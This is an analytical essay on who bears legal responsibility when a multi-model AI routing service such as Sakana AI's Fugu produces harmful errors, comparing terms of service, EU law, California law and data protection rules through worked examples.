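A worker's error also doesn't prove that its provider did anything wrong. If GPT-5.5 gets 3 percent of such builds wrong and OpenAI never promised better, OpenAI has still delivered the service the operator paid for when an occasional build is faulty. By the same reasoning, an operator whose coordinator usually chooses well isn't necessarily at fault for an occasional bad choice.

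To decide whether someone should have prevented a harm, American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it would probably avert. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that a final inspection by another worker costs 50 cents and prevents one failure in 2,000 runs. If a failure would cost $50,000, the inspection saves $25 per run on average and is worth buying. If a failure would cost $20, the inspection saves only one cent per run, which is less than its price. The operator decides whether to inspect, but only the customer knows how much is at stake. An operator could therefore let customers mark a request as high-stakes and pay for the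 extra check.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the general difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson proposed judging each official separately, by asking whether that person's acts or omissions contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. He rejected the easy solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or the whole organisation.

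By this standard, the model providers have a good excuse in many Fugu runs, because they don't learn who will rely on their model's work or whether anyone will check it. The operator has less of an excuse, because it designed the system that keeps this information from them.

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to software and added three more obstacles to accountability. People treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership rights while disclaiming responsibility for what their programs do. Many AI contracts fit this last description.

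In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody responsible for what a learning machine does. We normally hold people responsible only for what they can control, and the maker of a learning machine can't predict what it will do after training. This differs from the problem of many hands, where plenty of people may be responsible but it is hard to work out who is responsible for what.

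This seems right about single choices, since nobody at Sakana AI decided that GPT-5.5 should build a particular server. But an operator can control the risk without predicting each choice. If it knows that 2 percent of programming workflows end without a test, it can decide whether to accept that or require one. Lawmakers can also make a company compensate victims without finding it morally at fault, as they do with defective products.

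Cobbe, Veale and Singh observe in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023) that companies increasingly build AI products from other companies' services, connected by flows of data. Each company can see only a few links along the chain, up to what they call its accountability horizon. For Fugu, the customer's horizon and each model provider's horizon both end at the operator, Sakana AI. Only Sakana AI can see both the customer and the model providers, which is a strong reason for making it the first party to answer for errors.

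*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, proposes a rule for long chains of AI agents. At certain points, which the paper calls liability firebreaks, an agent that passes on work must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and get new authority from a person. Fugu's coordinator passes on work at every step, but its operator neither accepts full liability nor gets new authority from a person.

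### Whether a single seller makes responsibility simpler

A defender of combined services could reply that they make responsibility simpler, because the customer buys one answer from one company, under one contract, and has one place to complain. A customer that connected the same three models with its own code would have three contracts, and each provider could blame the other two or the customer's code.

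Some decisions about automated services support holding the operator responsible to the customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger did not have to find out who had built the chatbot.

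Building contracts often make the general contractor responsible to the owner for the electrician's mistakes, and the contractor later recovers the money from the electrician. OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) has a similar rule, under which OpenRouter remains responsible for the acts and omissions of its subcontractors, such as hosting companies. But the same clause excludes model providers, stating that they "are not subcontractors of OpenRouter".

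The reply is therefore right about whom to complain to. It is also right about who pays only if the seller accepts responsibility for the models behind its answer or the law imposes that responsibility.

### What Sakana AI's customers can recover

In its terms of September 28, 2026, Sakana AI states that it does not control the third parties whose services it uses and "disclaims responsibility for the resulting Output". All three workers it named at launch belonged to other companies, so this clause would have covered most of what Fugu produced.

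For some work, the customer's duty to verify each answer could also cancel much of the benefit. In a testimonial on Sakana AI's product page, a researcher reports getting a patent analysis in a few hours instead of three or four days, including connections between papers that the researcher would never have spotted. Checking those connections properly means reading the papers, which could take up much of the time saved.

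Damages are subject to two layers of limits, and the often-quoted cap is the second. For example, a customer might have paid $200 a month for the Max plan for a year and then lose $50,000 because Sakana AI was negligent.

- Under the main rule, Sakana AI pays nothing. It excludes all liability except for wilful misconduct or gross negligence.
- If the applicable law doesn't allow that exclusion, Sakana AI pays for direct losses up to the customer's last six months of payments. That is 6 × $200 = $1,200, or 2.4 percent of the loss.
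- If the $50,000 consists of lost profits, Sakana AI pays nothing under either layer.
- If the customer proves gross negligence, the cap no longer applies, but Sakana AI still excludes lost profits.

The second layer probably exists because some countries restrict complete exclusions. Japan's Consumer Contract Act, for example, makes them void against consumers. The cap would cover the whole $50,000 only if the customer spent about $8,333 a month.

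Proving gross negligence would be difficult. The best evidence might be that the coordinator stopped ordering tests after an update and that the company knew and did nothing. That evidence would be in the operator's own logs.

Some cap is reasonable, because a $200 subscription can't insure every project a customer might use it for. Whether this cap is too low depends on how often large losses happen. If one customer in 10,000 lost $50,000 in a given month, full compensation would cost $5 per customer per month. If one in 500 did, it would cost $100, or half the price of the plan. The operator can estimate this rate much better than its customers can.

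The customer's liability has no such limit. If a third party brings a claim against Sakana AI for harm allegedly caused by the customer's use of the service, the customer must cover the company's damages and legal fees.

### How other companies' terms compare

Sakana AI's terms are strict but not unusual. The table shows the general liability cap in each company's terms and what it would mean for a customer who had paid $200 a month for a year and lost $50,000. The amounts assume a direct loss and ordinary negligence.

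| Company | General cap on damages | Most the customer could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI | Nothing, or six months' payments where the law requires liability | $1,200 |
| GMI Cloud | One month's payments | $200 |
| OpenRouter | Twelve months' payments | $2,400 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Twelve months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | $2,400 |
| Anthropic | Twelve months' payments | $2,400 |
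| OpenAI | Twelve months' payments | $2,400 |

GMI Cloud, which resells access to other companies' models, says it acts "solely as a technical intermediary" and takes no responsibility for the models' outputs. That description fits a company that forwards a request to the model the customer named, but it would fit Fugu badly because Fugu's coordinator chooses the model and, in Fugu-Ultra, writes the instructions that model receives.

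On some platforms, customers contract directly with the provider of a third-party model, so they at least know which company they have a contract with. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), which cover hosting and fine-tuning, leave third-party models to a separate contract between the customer and the model's provider. On Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models, AI21 Labs sells its models itself and customers agree to its terms, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*.

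Under Sakana AI's terms, third-party providers' own terms, "as presented to You", govern their services. But Sakana AI generally doesn't tell Fugu customers which model answered, so it is unclear which provider's terms would apply to a given answer, or whether the customer ever agreed to them.

The providers' terms protect them against claims by the operator. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit its liability to the fees of the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses, even in claims for negligence or strict product liability. They also require the operator, as Anthropic's customer, to decide whether an output needs human review and to warn its users that outputs may contain factual errors. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has a similar cap, though not for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and makes the operator solely responsible for how it uses the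 outputs. Each company passes the duty to check outputs to its customer, so the duty ends up with the Fugu customer, who knows least about how the answer was produced.

Intellectual property is an exception, because both providers promise to defend their customers against certain infringement claims. But Anthropic excludes claims that arise from combining its outputs with other companies' technology, and OpenAI's general indemnity has a similar exclusion for combinations with its services. These exclusions could apply to a coordinator, because its purpose is to combine models. OpenAI's *Service Terms* warn that generated code may be subject to third-party licences. If GPT-5.5 drafts code, Opus rewrites it and the result infringes a copyright, each provider could argue that the combination is to blame. Even if the providers' promises applied, they would cover the operator, and Sakana AI's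 terms contain no matching promise to its own customers.

Anthropic's terms also prohibit reselling its services, or using them to build a competing product, without approval. Operators as large as Sakana AI may have negotiated different terms with their suppliers, such as higher caps or a broader indemnity.

Large customers can negotiate too. The most useful changes for a customer of a service like Fugu would be these:

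- The operator treats model providers as subcontractors and answers for their errors.
- The cap is a fixed sum that reflects the possible loss, not the subscription price.
- After a serious failure, the customer or an independent expert may see the routing record.
- The operator keeps that record for as long as the customer could bring a claim.

### Records and disputes

The last two changes matter because customers currently have no right to any record. Sakana AI has no obligation to store customers' prompts or answers, may delete them without notice, and makes customers responsible for their own backups, which can't include the coordinator's plan or the workers' replies.

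Sakana AI's (2026) privacy policy of July 21 sets no fixed retention period for personal data. The company keeps the data for as long as "reasonably necessary" for purposes that include investigating incidents and resolving disputes. This would allow it to keep a trace for years, but doesn't require it to.

Customers outside Japan must take disputes to arbitration in Los Angeles under California law. For claims of up to $50,000, Sakana AI pays all the arbitration fees unless the claim is frivolous or improper, and it won't seek its legal costs if it wins. A customer with a $50,000 loss could therefore bring a claim cheaply, but the award could not exceed the $1,200 cap.

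Other rules make it harder to learn from failures. Each customer must bring its claim alone, and the proceedings, the evidence and the award are confidential. Suppose the same routing fault harms 50 customers. The first to go to arbitration might obtain the coordinator's records and prove what went wrong, but the other 49 would generally have to start again without that evidence.

### The EU AI Act

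The European Union's AI Act sets duties that authorities enforce with fines. It does not give an injured person a claim for damages, although a breach can help that person win a case under other laws.

Lawmakers have recently changed its dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated July 8 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It entered into force on July 27, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the dates that matter here:

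| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Most other rules | August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

The Act assigns each company duties according to its role. Under Article 53 of the 2024 text, the provider of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that build the model into their systems. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to test them and report serious incidents. An operator like Sakana AI would be the provider of the combined AI system. Its coordinator would probably not count as a general-purpose model if it only produced scores for choosing a worker.

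The customer would usually be a deployer, with lighter duties. Article 25 changes this if the customer puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. A company that used a service like Fugu to rank job applicants could itself become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to document how the system works, including any third-party models in it, and it would need the operator's help to do so.

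Article 25 generally requires the original provider to supply the necessary information. An operator is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Sakana AI's usage policy prohibits automated decisions in employment, credit and healthcare "without sufficient involvement by qualified professionals". Because the policy allows such decisions with that involvement, it might not be clear enough to exempt the company.

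For high-risk systems, Article 12 requires automatic logging of events that help identify risks. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't state that a log must name each model inside a combined system, but an authority could reasonably require this, because a log with only the request and the answer would show little about how a risk arose. Ordinary uses, such as building a package server, carry no such logging duty.

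The Act can apply even if the service isn't offered in Europe, because Article 2 also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used there. This might happen if an American company used Fugu to screen applicants for a job in Paris.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, gives injured people a claim. It covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including cloud software, as a product. Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence.

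Article 8 is the most important rule for a combined service. The manufacturer of the whole product is liable for a defect even if a component caused it. The component's maker is also liable if the component was defective and the manufacturer built it into the product. If both are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the companies settle their shares afterward.

The injured person therefore doesn't have to identify the faulty model to claim against the operator. To claim against a provider such as OpenAI, they would have to show that its model took part and was defective. Under Article 11, a component maker is also not liable if the defect came from the product's design or the manufacturer's instructions. If the coordinator gave GPT-5.5 a bad subtask, OpenAI would have a strong defence and the operator would not.

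Article 9 of the directive also allows a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. If the company refuses, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

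An operator would thus have to disclose the trace or lose an important part of the case. But Article 9 covers only evidence that the company still has. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. An operator that deleted its traces after six months could have nothing left to disclose for most of that period. The claimant could then rely on the presumption for complex cases, which is harder to obtain.

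Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. They cannot claim for purely financial losses or for property and data used only for business. A company that lost $50,000 in sales because of a bad answer from an AI service therefore could not claim.

The third limit is less certain. The directive's recitals state that information is not a product, and in *VI v KRONE* (2021), under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The advice was to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. An operator could argue that a wrong answer from its service is also just information, and the claimant would reply that the software that produced the answer was defective.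 The claimant's argument is stronger when the service acts through function calls, for example by deleting files or changing device settings, because the software then causes the damage directly.

Contracts can't limit this liability towards the injured person, so a clause like Sakana AI's $1,200 cap would have no effect on such a claim. Caps between companies generally remain valid.

### American law

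The United States has no comparable federal statute, and most claims depend on state law. California law is the most relevant here because it governs Sakana AI's contracts with customers outside Japan.

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, addresses the responsibility gap by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. The rule applies to the operator, the model providers and a customer who used the answer.

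The law removes only that one defence. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable and present evidence that someone else was at fault. A provider could therefore argue that another company's model made the mistake. The injured person can sue the operator for its own negligence, such as failing to test its coordinator, without identifying the faulty model. But a negligence claim against a provider requires evidence about that provider's model.

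California's courts have sometimes helped people who couldn't tell which defendant had injured them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and one of them hit the plaintiff in the eye. The court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that his shot hadn't caused the injury. This rule would rarely help with a pool of models, because usually only one worker makes the decisive mistake and its provider may not have been careless. *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) is more similar. A patient woke from an operation with an injured shoulder, and the court required the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of his care to explain what had happened. A court that extended this reasoning to a combined service would put most of the burden of explanation on the operator, because only the operator has the full record.

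American courts may also treat a model as a component. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company and Google over her son's death, and a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, which resembles the European distinction between software and information. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the claim never went to trial. Unlike this plaintiff, someone harmed through a service with hidden routing might not know which company to sue.

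Negligence law also gives businesses little recourse for purely financial losses. Under the economic loss rule, a company that has suffered no injury or property damage must usually rely on its contract. A Fugu customer's contract caps Sakana AI's liability.

### Data protection and where the service is available

Data protection law raises the question of which companies handled a request even when nobody has suffered a loss, because a person whose data was in the request may want to know who received it. Fugu's customers can't find out. Sakana AI's privacy policy describes the recipients by category, such as "providers of the underlying infrastructure", and names no model provider. It mentions transfers to Japan and the United States.

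Sakana AI's terms prohibit customers from entering personal information about anyone, including themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the privacy policy, which lists prompts and uploaded files among the personal data the company may process. The rule would also be difficult to follow in practice, since even a request to summarise a week of emails would break it. Its main effect is that if personal data a customer entered is later exposed, the customer will already be in breach of contract.

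In a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that, with narrow exceptions, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people who ask to know which companies received their data, not just the categories of company. To answer reliably, an operator would need a routing record for every request. In California, by contrast, the right that Sakana AI describes covers only the categories of third parties.

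The GDPR also requires a company that processes data for a customer to get the customer's permission before involving another processor, and to answer to the customer for that processor's failures. A person who suffers damage can claim full compensation from any company that was involved in the processing and is responsible for the breach. As under the rule for defective products, the companies divide the cost among themselves later.

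OpenRouter and GMI Cloud are intermediaries with similar businesses, but they interpret their data protection roles in opposite ways. OpenRouter accepts that it processes personal data on its customers' behalf, and lets them exclude particular model providers. GMI Cloud states that it is neither a controller nor a processor, and that only the customer and the model providers have those roles. GMI Cloud's position is hard to defend under the GDPR, because a company's role depends on what it does with the data, and transmission counts as processing.

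Sakana AI doesn't offer Fugu in the EU or the wider European Economic Area while it works on compliance. Its terms of service also exclude the United Kingdom and Switzerland, which have data protection laws similar to the EU's. The product page doesn't mention these two exclusions, so a British company that read only that page could build software on Fugu before discovering that the terms don't permit it.

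Sakana AI hasn't said which requirements are causing the delay, but hidden routing would be an obvious difficulty. The company could address this by giving European customers a list of every provider in the pool and recording which one received each request, then disclosing that record only to those entitled to see it.

### One harmful answer under three sets of rules

To compare the rules, suppose a company offers a service with Fugu-Ultra's design and Sakana AI's terms in both the EU and California. A homeowner on the $200 plan asks it to put the heating into a low-power mode while they are away on a winter trip. GPT-5.5 sends the command and mistakenly turns off the frost protection. The coordinator assigns Opus to check that the settings are safe, but Opus reads an old schedule instead of the current settings. A pipe bursts and causes $50,000 of damage in the homeowner's flat and another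 $50,000 in the flat below.

The table shows what each victim could recover. For comparison, it includes a business customer that lost $50,000 in sales because of a different wrong answer.

| Person with a $50,000 loss | Contract | EU product liability | Negligence in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner | At most $1,200 from the operator | Up to $50,000 from the operator | At most $1,200 from the operator, and more from a provider only if it was negligent |
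| Neighbour | Nothing, having no contract | $50,000 from the operator | Up to $50,000 from anyone whose negligence contributed |
| Business customer | Nothing for lost profits | Nothing | Usually nothing |

Under the contract, it makes no difference which model turned off the frost protection, because the operator disclaims responsibility for all of them. An EU court might strike out the cap as unfair to a consumer, but the homeowner would still have to prove a breach of contract.

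Under EU product liability law, both victims would argue that a service is defective if it turns off frost protection and then confirms that the settings are safe. If the court agreed, the operator would be liable whether the fault lay with GPT-5.5, Opus or the coordinator. The court could reduce the homeowner's award for carelessness, such as leaving for a week without looking at the thermostat. A 30 percent reduction would leave the homeowner $35,000. The neighbour would still get the full $50,000, because someone else's carelessness doesn't reduce an innocent person's claim. The operator would pay $85,000 in total.

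The identity of the faulty model would matter only then. To recover money from OpenAI, the operator would have to show that GPT-5.5 was defective and that the instructions from the operator's own coordinator were not to blame, using attribution methods that often pick the wrong step. OpenAI's liability would also be capped at 12 months of the operator's payments. That might cover a large operator's claim, but a small operator could bear most of the loss itself.

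In a California negligence case, the neighbour would have to prove that someone was careless. Suppose the jury assigned 50 percent of the fault to the operator for inadequate testing, 30 percent to the homeowner and 20 percent to OpenAI for ignoring a known weakness in its model. Their shares of the neighbour's $50,000 would be $25,000, $15,000 and $10,000. Because the loss is economic, the neighbour could collect the whole amount from any of the three, and whoever paid could then recover the other two's shares from them.

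The operator could then use the indemnity in its terms to ask the homeowner to repay its $25,000. If a company was actively negligent, California's courts often read a general indemnity in its favour narrowly, so the homeowner might defeat this claim. If the claim succeeded, the homeowner would owe $40,000 for the neighbour's flat. Together with the $50,000 of uncompensated damage upstairs, that would leave the homeowner with $90,000 of the $100,000 loss, even though a jury had found the homeowner 30 percent at fault.
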